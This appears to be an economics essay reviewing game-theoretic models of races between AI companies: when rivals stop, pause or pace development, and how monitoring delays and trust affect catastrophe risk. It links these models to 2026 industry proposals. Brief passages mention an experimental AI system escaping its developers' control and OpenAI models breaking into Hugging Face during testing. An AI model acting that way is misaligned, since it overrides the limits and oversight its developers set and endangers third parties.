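Suppose the leader keeps 80% and tests catch 90%, as before, but each company bears half of the $1 billion loss, whoever caused it. A company that waits while its rival releases now expects to lose $220 million instead of earning $80 million. One that releases alone expects to earn $420 million instead of $120 million, because its rival bears half the loss. The other two figures don't change. Releasing now is better whatever the rival does, so a race that depended on fear of the rival releasing is now certain. The free-riding in the third column also disappears, since a company can no longer avoid the loss from an accident by letting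 its rival go first.

If the loss rises to $1.2 billion for each company, a company whose rival releases expects to lose $320 million by releasing too and $640 million by waiting. The difference is $320 million, the same as with the smaller loss, so the size of the loss doesn't affect the choice when the rival releases. But if the rival waits, releasing alone brings an expected profit of zero, while testing first brings $63 million. A large enough shared loss therefore makes mutual waiting an equilibrium again, but racing remains an equilibrium however large the loss is.

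### Pauses while results are pending

Companies may also hold back because a rival might already have won without knowing it. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, study a race in which results arrive some time after the investment that produces them. Investors arrive one after another, and each decides once how much to put into an idea that may not work. The first success takes the whole prize. Their model has no accidents, so the only risks are that the idea is hopeless and that an earlier investor succeeds first.

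In one of their numerical examples, results take one unit of time to arrive, say a year, and investors initially think there is a 40% chance that the idea can work. They invest at full capacity for about six months, then stop because the risk that an earlier investor has already won, added to the doubt about the idea itself, makes further investment not worth its cost. After a year, the first results come in and are failures. These failures make investors less hopeful about the idea but also reduce the number of earlier investors who might still win, so investment resumes at 40% of capacity. It declines to about 32% before the next break, and the third burst starts at only 13%. If investors initially think there is a 90% chance that the idea can work, there are no breaks, and investment declines after the initial period.

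Klein and colleagues compare this with a single agency that directs all the investment. The agency would invest the same total amount as the competing investors but less of it at the start, since it can wait for earlier results before spending more. Free-riding can't explain the competitors' excessive early investment, because each investor acts only once and gains nothing from what later investors discover.

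A long training run or safety trial could have a similar effect in AI. If several companies are waiting for results from the same approach, others may stop investing in it and return when those results disappoint. An outsider could mistake this pause for caution, but in this model it has nothing to do with danger.

### When a laggard takes the risk

In most of the models so far, the rivals are equally advanced. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states, one of which may be ahead. Each gains technical knowledge at random times, and in every period it can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is the most likely to win the race but the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can win without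 risk.

A state gets 0 if it wins, -1 if there is a disaster and -e if its rival wins. The number e, which Stafford and colleagues call "enmity", is between 0 and 1, so a disaster is always worse than losing. In a simplified version of their game, a laggard is certain to lose unless it acts now. Its crude version of the technology has a 39% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of failing harmlessly, in which case the rival wins. The laggard expects -0.11 - 0.5e if it gambles and -e if it doesn't, so it gambles if e is above 0.22. If the crude version had only a 9% chance of winning and the same chance of causing a disaster, e would have to be above 0.55.

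The full model also lets the laggard wait and hope to catch up. A hostile and fairly capable laggard still prefers to gamble. If it catches up, it can achieve the same performance with a technology it understands better, and the risk of disaster falls. A laggard that is less hostile, or too far behind to have much chance, waits. If this laggard catches up, the race becomes more dangerous, because both sides then have a reason to use the technology. A close race can therefore be safer or more dangerous than an unequal one, but greater hostility never makes either safer.

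The leader may respond to a reckless laggard by taking more risk itself, partly to win before the laggard causes a disaster. This resembles the saviour premium, except that here the leader is actually safer and doesn't just believe it is. Stafford and colleagues find similar patterns when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, so the pressure to take risks doesn't depend on sharing the loss.

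Safety research can also backfire in this model. In one example with low enmity, both states use their most powerful versions of the technology at every stage if each use carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard holds back, and above 20% the leader does too, until the laggard catches up and both use a weaker version. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would lead both states to use technology they had held back, raising the overall chance of disaster. Once both are using their most powerful versions, further safety improvements do reduce the danger. More hostile states reach this point sooner because they are willing to use riskier technology.

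## When will rivals stop, if stopping is final?

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the heads of two rival AI companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, said they would prefer AI to develop more slowly. Hassabis thought a slightly slower pace might help society to "get this right". When asked on another panel whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, he said "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. But Amodei thought it would be very hard to get "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down".

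Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with these remarks, which they take to suggest that each company would slow down only if its rivals did. They treat the two panels as one, so Amodei seems to endorse a pause when he was agreeing to a slower pace. They then model how far two such rivals would go before both stopped for good.

### Two firms and one frontier

Two firms start with equally advanced technology and improve it at the same steady speed. Each can stop at any time but can never restart. A firm that has stopped keeps earning money from what it has built, but its profit shrinks while its rival advances. A catastrophe would permanently end both firms' profits. Its hazard rate λ depends only on the more advanced of the two technologies, and both firms know how λ rises as that technology improves. Only development carries this risk, so the risk ends when both firms have stopped.

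If the danger is instead an unknown threshold, as in Diekert's reservoir, λ is the hazard rate of crossing it. Unlike Diekert's users, the firms can't jump to a new level in one step, and the danger depends on the leader's level rather than the firms' total.

To see when a firm should stop, suppose its rival already has. Let π be the firm's yearly profit, g the proportional rate at which further development raises that profit, and r the discount rate. Stopping now is worth π/r. If the firm continues for a short time dt, it earns π·dt, survives with probability 1 - λ·dt, and then has a safe income of π(1 + g·dt) a year. In today's money this comes to

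π/r + (π/r)(g - λ)dt.

The firm should therefore continue as long as g is greater than λ, which means the extra profit is worth the risk of losing everything. The discount rate doesn't affect the choice because the firm earns its current profit either way.

### How far the technology goes

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, development pays in two ways. It raises the value of the firm's own product at a rate β, and it takes market share from the rival. A number γ measures how strongly market shares respond to a lead. If γ is 0, each firm always has half the market. If γ is 1, a firm that is one year ahead has 73%. The proportional gain from development is

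g = β + γ × (the rival's market share).

Let β = 0.3 and let the hazard after t years of development be 0.2·exp(0.4t), so it starts at 0.2 a year and doubles about every 21 months. With γ = 1, two level firms each have a g of 0.8. The hazard reaches 0.8 after ln(0.8/0.2)/0.4 years, or about 3.47, which is the ceiling beyond which neither firm will go.

The stopping time also has a lower bound, which is when a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. The rival's share after t years would then be 1/(exp(t) + 1). The firm would stop at 1.91 years, when this share has fallen to 13% and g and the hazard are both about 0.43.

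The chance of a catastrophe within t years of development is 1 - exp(-0.5(exp(0.4t) - 1)), which gives:

| | Years of development | Chance of catastrophe on the way |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0, floor and ceiling | 1.01 | 22% |
| γ = 1, floor | 1.91 | 44% |
| γ = 1, ceiling | 3.47 | 78% |

The first row is also the cooperative benchmark when γ is 1, because two firms together gain nothing by taking customers from each other. Suppose the whole market is worth $1 billion a year at the start and the discount rate is 10%. Each firm could then expect $5.3 billion if both stopped after 1.01 years, and $5.0 billion if neither developed anything. If both go to the ceiling, each can expect $3.6 billion, which is less than if they had never started.

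Competition matters much less in another example from the July 2026 version of Fudenberg and Koh's paper, where the firms sell the same product and development only lowers their costs. At one set of values, the floor is 0.51 and the ceiling is 0.59, and the chance of catastrophe is 23% or 25%. If customers would pay almost twice as much, both firms stop at once, because they already earn good margins and lower costs would add proportionally little to their profit. Diekert's users were likewise more cautious when they already had a lot to lose.

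### Why neither firm goes past the ceiling

Suppose both firms reach the ceiling and A stops. B sees this immediately and stops too, because continuing alone would raise its profit at a rate of at most 0.8, and the hazard is already 0.8 and rising. A can therefore end the danger by stopping. If A continued instead, at best it would advance while B stood still, which is no longer worth the risk. The same is true for B, so neither continues.

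The argument works backwards from what the last active firm would do. It holds for any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows the others will see it stop and the last one left will want to stop too. Firms will not race past the ceiling here because each can respond to the others' choices. In the earlier two-developer illustration, neither developer could respond to the other's choice, so mutual racing could be an equilibrium.

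The floor holds because, in this model, a more advanced rival makes further development more attractive. The last firm to stop has a rival at or beyond the starting line, so it goes at least as far as it would against a rival that had never started. The two firms can't stop together before that point, since each would rather continue once the other had stopped.

Below the ceiling, knowing that a rival will see a stop doesn't help. After two years, with the same market and discount rate as before, a firm that has survived can expect, in billions of dollars:

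| | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both stop | 9.1 |
| Its rival stops and it continues to 2.8 years | 10.5 |
| It stops and its rival continues to 2.8 years | 3.9 |
| Both continue to the ceiling | 6.1 |

Each firm would prefer that both stop, but does better by continuing whether or not the other stops. Two executives in this position could truthfully say at Davos that they would support a pause if everybody joined, and then carry on if their rival paused. Transformer described the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, which fits these numbers. Fudenberg and Koh treat the remarks as describing a coordination problem, which fits firms that have reached the ceiling, because each would then stop if the other did.

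The two readings imply different remedies. Below the ceiling, firms need the enforceable agreement that Amodei mentioned, while at the ceiling they only need to see each other's decisions and expect their rivals to respond sensibly. The remarks don't show which situation the companies are in. It would have been more revealing to ask Hassabis whether Google DeepMind would keep going if its rivals had already stopped.

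If market shares respond strongly enough to a lead, one firm may prefer to stop before the ceiling. At γ = 2, for example, the ceiling is at 4.7 years, and only 6% of races would get there without a catastrophe. A firm that is sure its rival won't stop first does best to stop at about 3.9 years. The rival then pulls ahead, soon has little market share left to win, and stops at about 4.2 years. The first firm ends up with the smaller share, but the market's chance of surviving rises from 6% to 12%.

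Fudenberg and Koh prove that both firms stop at the ceiling in every equilibrium if and only if stopping together there is worth more than stopping first at any earlier date. In the example, this holds for γ up to about 1.8. In that case, a firm would stop early only if it feared that its rival might stop first at some later date, when even going second would be worse than stopping now. The rival, in turn, would stop then only if it had a similar fear about a still later date. This chain of fears cannot continue indefinitely because there are eventually no later dates before the ceiling, so neither firm stops early.

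### When news of a stop arrives late

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random monitoring delay. The news is conclusive, but until it arrives the firm can't tell whether its rival is still developing or has recently stopped. If the firms survive, the rival always learns of the stop eventually, whereas work stays hidden in Bonatti and Hörner's model. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind, and its rival's work can still ruin it.

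In their example, each year of a firm's own development raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, and each year of its rival's development lowers it at a rate of 0.25. The hazard is constant at 1 a year and the discount rate is 10%. Because the hazard exceeds 0.5 from the start, the ceiling is zero, and with instant monitoring both firms would stop immediately. The formulas give these values for one firm, in years of current profit:

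| | Average delay of two years | Average delay of six months |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 | 10 |
| Its rival stops now, and it stops when it finds out | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| It stops now, and its rival stops on finding out | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Both continue until a catastrophe | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| It stops now, and its rival never does | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If monitoring is slow enough, the value of stopping first falls below the 1.2 from racing. It is then an equilibrium for both firms to continue until a catastrophe, which is certain to come. With a for the gain from a firm's own development and b for the harm from its rival's, this happens if the average delay is at least

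(λ - a + b) / (ra).

With these numbers, the threshold is a delay of 15 years. The average time to a catastrophe is one year, so news delayed that long would almost always come too late. Yet if the delay were slightly shorter, stopping first would be worthwhile, because a safe future is worth so much more than a race that even a small chance of reaching it is enough. If the hazard were only just above 0.5, the threshold would still be five years. Delays of weeks or months would therefore not keep these two firms racing forever. The threshold is lower for much more impatient firms, falling to three years in the original example at a discount rate of 50%.

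With faster monitoring, both firms stop eventually in every equilibrium, but each would rather the other stopped first, a situation economists call a war of attrition. With an average delay of one month, a firm that outlasts its rival gains about half a year's profit compared with stopping first. Every month that both hold out costs each firm slightly more than that, so neither waits long, and the firms overshoot the ceiling by an amount of the same order as the delay.

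The guarantee behind this result is weak when monitoring is only moderately fast. In the example, Fudenberg and Koh's formula for the largest possible average overshoot applies only to delays shorter than about 19 days. With a one-week delay, the formula gives about five months, and the chance of a catastrophe during an overshoot that long would be more than a third. The actual overshoot may be much smaller.

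An AI company could announce that it had stopped, but a rival might not believe it. Past the ceiling, a company that shared these payoffs would gain only a short lead by lying, since it too would want to stop once its rival had. A company that meant to continue regardless would gain more. Six months after Davos, Hassabis called for a US-led body to test the most advanced models, which companies would at first submit voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Because the tests would cover only models that a company was about to release, they could not confirm that it had stopped developing more advanced ones.

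### When a rival might never stop

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be "crazy", meaning it will never stop. A rational firm knows its own type but not its rival's, so stopping is a risk. If it stops and its rival never does, it gets 0.7 instead of the 1.2 from racing, as the table above shows.

One way for rational firms to avoid disaster is for both to stop immediately, without waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Each is then tempted to continue until it has that proof. With a two-year delay, waiting for proof lowers a firm's payoff by 4.5 if the rival is rational (from 10 to 5.5) and raises it by 0.4 if the rival is crazy (from 0.7 to 1.2, with the difference calculated before rounding). Stopping without proof is therefore better if the probability that the rival is rational is above about 9%.

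Alternatively, one firm could stop first and rely on a rational rival to follow. Compared with racing, this gains about 2.1 if the rival is rational and loses 0.4 if it is crazy, so it is worthwhile if q is above about 17%. With a two-year delay, trust therefore falls into three zones:

- Below 9%, no rational firm ever stops, and a catastrophe is certain in every equilibrium.
- From 9% to 17%, it is an equilibrium for rational firms to stop immediately, and another for them to race forever.
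- Above 17%, stopping immediately is still an equilibrium, but certain ruin is not. If q is 50%, two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most about 4%.

Distrust is more damaging than delay. Slow news makes endless racing one possible equilibrium, while too little trust makes it the only one.

Faster monitoring can also make matters worse before it improves them. Suppose each firm sees only a one-in-twelve chance that its rival is rational. If the average monitoring delay is longer than about two and a quarter years, there is an equilibrium in which both stop immediately, because waiting for proof would take too long. With a shorter delay, waiting becomes attractive and this equilibrium disappears. But stopping first is still not worth the risk unless the delay is below about seven months, so between these two thresholds the firms race until catastrophe in every equilibrium.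 Even below seven months, the guarantee that rational firms will stop is weak near the threshold. With a three-month delay, two rational firms could still race forever with a probability of up to 55%.

All the critical values of q in this example are low. Two firms that gave each other a 50% chance of being rational would be in the top zone even with a delay of seven years. The values are low partly because the hazard is extreme. If it were 0.55 a year instead of 1, a firm facing a six-month delay would need a q of about 23%, rather than 8%, to stop first.

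A real rival can behave like the crazy type without being irrational. A company that thought the danger was small would keep going, as would a government that considered second place as bad as ruin. The relevant doubt is whether the rival sees the same danger and would act on it. Amodei reasoned along these lines at Davos. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said that companies couldn't slow down because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he argued, the competition would be between himself and Hassabis, and he was very confident that the two of them could work that out.

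In the model's terms, Amodei trusts Google DeepMind and doubts China. The contest example partly supports his argument. A leader whose only rival is stuck at the start stops at the floor, with a 44% chance of catastrophe on the way, while two level rivals go on to the ceiling, with a 78% chance. But chip controls would leave two American companies level with each other. In the model, they would still race to the ceiling, however well they trusted and observed each other, unless they could bind themselves to stop sooner. Amodei's argument therefore depends mostly on his confidence that he and Hassabis could reach an agreement.

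### More firms, unequal firms and lasting danger

The AI industry has more than two leading companies, so we can extend the contest example to n equal firms. Each firm's rivals together hold a share of 1 - 1/n, so each firm has more business to take from others as n grows. With γ = 1, the ceiling rises from 3.47 years for two firms to 3.94 for three and 4.48 for ten. The chance of a catastrophe before the ceiling is reached rises from 78% to 85% and 92%.

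In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that market structure matters when firms race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human abilities across the board. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect to lose from achieving AGI. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous when it arrives depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size.

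Fudenberg and Koh's firms also start level, so their model leaves out a problem that a leader would face. If the danger lies at an unknown threshold, a laggard can safely go as far as the leader already has. A leader that stops therefore loses its advantage, because the laggard can catch up without risk and only then has to decide whether to stop. Some laggards may gamble on going further, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues.

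Two variants in an appendix to *Racing to Ruin* change the hazard. In the first, every active firm adds to it. This doesn't lower the ceiling, because the last firm to stop considers only the hazard from its own work. If two active firms doubled the hazard in the contest example and still stopped at 3.47 years, the chance of catastrophe would be 95% instead of 78%.

In the second variant, the hazard stays at the level it had reached when both firms stopped. Stopping therefore only prevents it from rising further, and a firm should continue as long as g exceeds λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard is rising. A firm that already faces a high hazard has less of a future to protect, so a further increase deters it less. In the contest example, λ′/(r + λ) never reaches 0.4, while g is 0.8 when the two firms are level, so there is no ceiling. A cooperating pair would still stop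 after 1.01 years.

The assumption that stopping ends the risk is the most doubtful one for AI. If the main risk is that an experimental system escapes its developers' control during training, stopping development might remove most of it. But people can steal or misuse a finished model years after its developer has stopped working on anything better. The more of the danger comes from existing systems, the less useful the ceiling is for predicting where AI companies would stop.

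### If a stopped firm could start again

Fudenberg and Koh defend the assumption that stopping is irreversible by arguing that rebuilding teams, infrastructure and organisation would be very costly for a firm. This could be true of a company that closed its research laboratory, but it was not true of OpenAI and Anthropic when they paused in 2026. Each resumed training within weeks or months, with its staff and computers still in place.

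Irreversibility makes a stop believable, because a firm that has stopped can't secretly restart, but it also leaves that firm unable to retaliate if its rival continues. In the two-year table, a firm that continues alone gets $10.5 billion instead of $9.1 billion, but only because its rival can't restart. If the rival could restart immediately and both then went to the ceiling, continuing would bring only about $6.1 billion. The threat of a restart could therefore sustain an earlier and much safer stop than any possible in *Racing to Ruin*.

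At the ceiling, a firm has no reason to restart alone, but it might restart if it expected its rival to do so or if development became more profitable. The outcome would then depend on how quickly each firm could detect a restart, as well as a stop. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh drop the assumption that stopping is final and let firms choose how fast to advance while safety work catches up.

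## Can rivals slow down together and speed up again?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can each switch at any moment to any speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, so one unit is a year of development at full speed. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, that the firms can't influence. It could represent the state of research on controlling AI, or how well institutions have prepared. A catastrophe that ruins both firms can happen only while the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold.

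A system that has passed the safety threshold stays dangerous while its developer pauses, until the threshold catches up. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger ended as soon as both firms stopped, but they could never start again.

### What racing and pacing are worth

A firm developing at full speed raises its own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. Suppose α = 0.3, β = 0.2, g = 0.5 and the discount rate r = 0.15, and that the hazard is a constant λ₀ = 0.1 a year whenever the leader is above the threshold.

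A firm that follows the racing strategy develops at full speed whatever happens. If two level firms start at the threshold and both race, their profits grow at α - β = 0.1 a year until a catastrophe ends them. In years of current profit, this is worth

1/(r - α + β + λ₀) = 1/0.15, or about 6.7.

Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. This adds no danger, because the hazard depends only on the leader, and it shortens the leader's wait. The leader chooses whether to hold back until then or to race on. Level firms race while they are below the threshold and advance at its speed once they reach it. Their profits then grow at g(α - β) = 0.05 a year without any risk, which is worth

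1/(r - g(α - β)) = 1/0.1 = 10.

### Why a shared preference is not enough

Both firms prefer pacing, but that does not settle what they will do. Suppose that each had to choose one speed forever, starting level at the threshold. The same method gives these values for a firm:

| | Its rival paces | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It paces | 10 | 3.3 |
| It races | 20 | 6.7 |

Each firm does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, the term used in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But if each firm can see the other's speed and respond at once, neither can expect to get the 20 from racing while the other paces. A firm that speeds up starts a race and gets 6.7. In that case, pacing is an equilibrium whenever both firms prefer pacing together to racing each other.

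Racing can also be an equilibrium. If a firm is sure that an equally advanced rival will race forever, slowing down would cost it profit without reducing the danger, because the rival would still be ahead of safety.

A leader has more influence. Suppose it is at the threshold with a lead of half a year's development. If it slows to the speed of safety, the danger disappears for a year, until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, the leader's position is worth 9.1. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for one safe year, and its position is worth 6.4, slightly less than the 6.7 from racing all along. The leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do a year later.

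Slowing from full speed to the speed of safety lowers the growth of each firm's profit by (1 - g)(α - β) = 0.05 a year if both do it. For a leader that does it alone, the loss is (1 - g)α = 0.15. Fudenberg and Koh prove that these two numbers divide the hazard into three ranges:

- Below 0.05, racing is an equilibrium, and no Markov perfect equilibrium has level firms pacing forever.
- From 0.05 to 0.15, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
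- Above 0.15, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because a leader would slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

Firms in the lowest hazard range race because they prefer it to pacing. At a hazard of 0.03, racing is worth 12.5 to each firm, despite a 26% chance of catastrophe within ten years. The only harm from a catastrophe that the model includes is the firms' lost profits. If the firms also bore some of society's losses, pacing would be easier to sustain.

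### Large gaps, safety progress and patience

Firms that follow the pacing strategy do not always slow down. If they are level but already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, and the hazard continues during the pause. With the numbers above, pausing is worthwhile only if it will last less than about 3.2 years, which means the firms are no more than about 1.6 years of full-speed development ahead of safety. If they are further ahead, they race. A pause of the maximum length carries a 28% chance of catastrophe.

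A large lead also prevents pacing. A leader at the threshold will wait for a rival that is a year or two of development behind, but if the gap is more than about 2.7 years, the leader would give up too much by waiting and prefers to race forever.

Faster safety work helps because firms give up less by keeping pace with it. If g were above two thirds instead of 0.5, a hazard of 0.1 would be in the top range and racing would no longer be an equilibrium. Faster safety work also makes racing less dangerous, because racing firms move away from the threshold more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh show that this second effect never outweighs the first, but it can still matter. If the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with the distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however close g is to 1.

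When the hazard rises with distance, the three ranges apply to the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value. The effective hazard is lower for less patient firms, because the greatest danger comes late in a race and they give it less weight. If the hazard rises by two percentage points for every year that both firms race, firms with a discount rate of 15% have an effective hazard of 0.097, and pacing is possible. At a discount rate of 50%, the effective hazard is 0.042, and level firms cannot keep pacing in any Markov perfect equilibrium.

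### Threats to race and threats to stop

In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, firms can also punish past conduct. Both might pace until one departs from the plan, and then race forever. Fudenberg and Koh analyse this threat for a wider class of profits, assuming that the hazard never rises so high that a firm would refuse to race. The threat can sustain permanent pacing if and only if each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing at every capability level they will reach. Otherwise, a firm would break away on reaching a level where it preferred joint racing.

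Hörner and colleagues use the opposite threat in their experimentation games: if one player holds back, everyone else stops experimenting. This threat can fail after a success, because the players may be so optimistic that they would rather carry on than punish anyone. If payoffs contain continuous random noise, as in Bolton and Harris's model, beliefs barely change between decisions, so the threat remains credible and free-riding disappears. Free-riding also disappears if each success is only weak evidence that the risky project is good. If a success is strong evidence, the threat removes only part of the free-riding. After a conclusive success, the players can't punish anyone this way because they all want to continue the risky project permanently.

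Their proofs exclude sudden bad news, which keeps the equations solvable but leaves out the accidents in *Breakdowns*.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model already know the hazard, so no news can interfere with their threat to race. In the experimentation games, players instead punish each other by being cautious. The threat to race suits competitors better, because an AI company might be glad if its rivals stopped but not if they raced. However, carrying out that threat endangers everyone, including people outside the industry.

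Cooperation of this kind is not necessarily safe either. In the running example, both firms could do better than the 10 they get from pacing if they took turns developing beyond the threshold. During a firm's turn, its profit grows at 0.3 a year, while discounting and the hazard together take away only 0.25, so a firm that waits can expect a profitable turn later. The best arrangement for the firms would then include a risk of catastrophe that pacing avoids.

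Fudenberg and Koh set a limit on how dangerous any subgame-perfect equilibrium can be. Two level firms at the threshold can each guarantee themselves the value of racing. A firm can often guarantee more by pausing first, because a catastrophe would also ruin its rival, which therefore has its own reason to avoid one. Repeating this argument from later dates to earlier ones raises the guarantee step by step. Fudenberg and Koh then calculate the most that the two firms could earn on average with a given chance of catastrophe by a given date. If that is less than the guarantee, no equilibrium can have that high a chance of catastrophe by that date.

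This limit holds only if r is greater than α and g is above one half, and the running example meets neither condition. The matching result for low hazards, that racing is the only subgame-perfect outcome, also applies narrowly. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, it would require a discount rate of at least 125% a year. For more patient firms, the theory allows many outcomes.

### When capabilities stay hidden

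All this assumes that firms see each other's progress immediately, but AI companies use their best models internally before they release them. In the last part of the paper, a new capability becomes visible to the rival, earns money and creates danger only after a fixed monitoring delay of L years.

A firm can now race for L years before its rival responds. By then it has a lead of (1 - g)L that the rival can never close. With the numbers above, breaking away from pacing is worth

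20 - 13.3·exp(-0.05L),

which rises from 6.7 with no delay towards the 20 that a firm would get if its rival never found out. It passes 10, the value of pacing, when L is about 5.8 years. With a longer delay, the firms are back in a prisoner's dilemma, where both prefer pacing but neither would stick to it.

The longest delay at which pacing survives depends heavily on the hazard:

| Hazard rate a year | Longest delay |
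|---|---|
| 0.055 | 6 months |
| 0.06 | 1 year |
| 0.08 | 3.1 years |
| 0.10 | 5.8 years |
| 0.15 or more | No limit |

A delay of a few months between training and release would thus prevent pacing only if the hazard were barely high enough for the firms to want pacing. When the hazard is in the middle range, racing is an equilibrium at every delay, so shorter delays make pacing possible but not certain.

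The assumption that internal models are harmless until release is doubtful, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing. A secret race that is dangerous from the start is less attractive to the firm that begins it, but it also exposes everyone to the danger before a rival can react.

### The proposals of late 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to slow down so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". He feared that more capable agents with faults like those in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage, and he was also concerned that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

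In the model, that acceleration makes pacing harder unless AI speeds up safety work as much as it speeds up development. Suppose the hazard is 0.08 and AI tools let firms develop 40% faster at full speed, while safety work advances as before. The value of racing then rises from 7.7 to 11.1, above the 10 from pacing, so the firms would choose to race even if they trusted each other completely. If safety work also sped up by 40%, pacing would be worth 12.5 and the firms would prefer it again.

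Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, ongoing access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

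Fudenberg and Koh mention embedded evaluators as a way to shorten the monitoring delay. This requires rivals to learn at least the outline of what the evaluators see. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* partly does this by publishing how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. A company that discloses this information gives up the chance to race in secret, which makes its promise to pace itself more believable. But disclosure teaches the company nothing about its rivals, so both sides have to do it.

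The firms also need a common threshold. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would agree on the limits and have safeguards ready before each step up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing such limits partly on "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training.

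A company that stays below a limit until its safeguards are ready, then moves up to the next limit, is following something close to the pacing strategy. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threshold rises by itself and both firms know where it is, while under OpenAI's proposal somebody has to decide when the safeguards are good enough. If each company decides for itself, one that wants to speed up can declare its safeguards ready before they are, and its rivals will find it hard to tell the false claim from real progress.

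Pachocki also published OpenAI's own perplexity figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as acknowledging that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Pachocki treated this as a drawback, but in the model it also helps a company that wants pacing to last, because rivals can see that the company isn't racing.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) shared the company's equivalent figures and offered to work on common measures, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on this one. The measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

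A gap like this could do more harm than a monitoring delay. In the model, capability is a single number that rivals eventually see. But if a company can respect the agreed limit while racing in ways it doesn't cover, its rivals may never have clear grounds to respond, and the reward for breaking away approaches the 20 in the table instead of the 6.7.

Even with good measurements, both equilibria would remain possible, and companies would slow down together only if each expected the others to do so. Lawfare quotes one leading company as expecting to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". Such a pledge rules out unconditional racing, but if every company makes it and waits for the others to act first, nobody slows down. The companies could solve this by agreeing on a date, although Lawfare warns that uncertainty about competition law discourages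 such agreements.

In November, Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before using new frontier models to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes putting speed limits into law, but calls a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable. Pacing can do without a pause only if AI has not yet outrun what safety work can handle, in which case companies can keep advancing at the speed safety work allows. If AI is already ahead, as Amodei's fears about the next 6 to 12 months might suggest, the pacing strategy calls for a pause first.

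### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team make sure the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

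Gan uses a model of three companies to ask whether this would slow a race. Each company chooses once what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Reaching very advanced AI earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins them all.

A company will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by enough. For companies under a common rule, the necessary reduction is simply the monthly discount rate r, because a rule that delays everyone equally does not change who wins. For N companies that race, it is

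Nr + κ(N - 1)π.

Here κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. The first term is Nr instead of r because each company counts only its own share of the hazard it creates. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, each month of delay must reduce the hazard by 8.25 percentage points, 33 times as much as under a common rule.

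Gan applies this to the period between AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field:

| | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three companies race | 75% |
| One slows to the cooperative pace and the others respond | 57% |
| All race but spend 25% of their computing power on safety, up from 5% | 54% |
| A common rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months | 47% |
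| A common rule without a limit on the delay | 6% |

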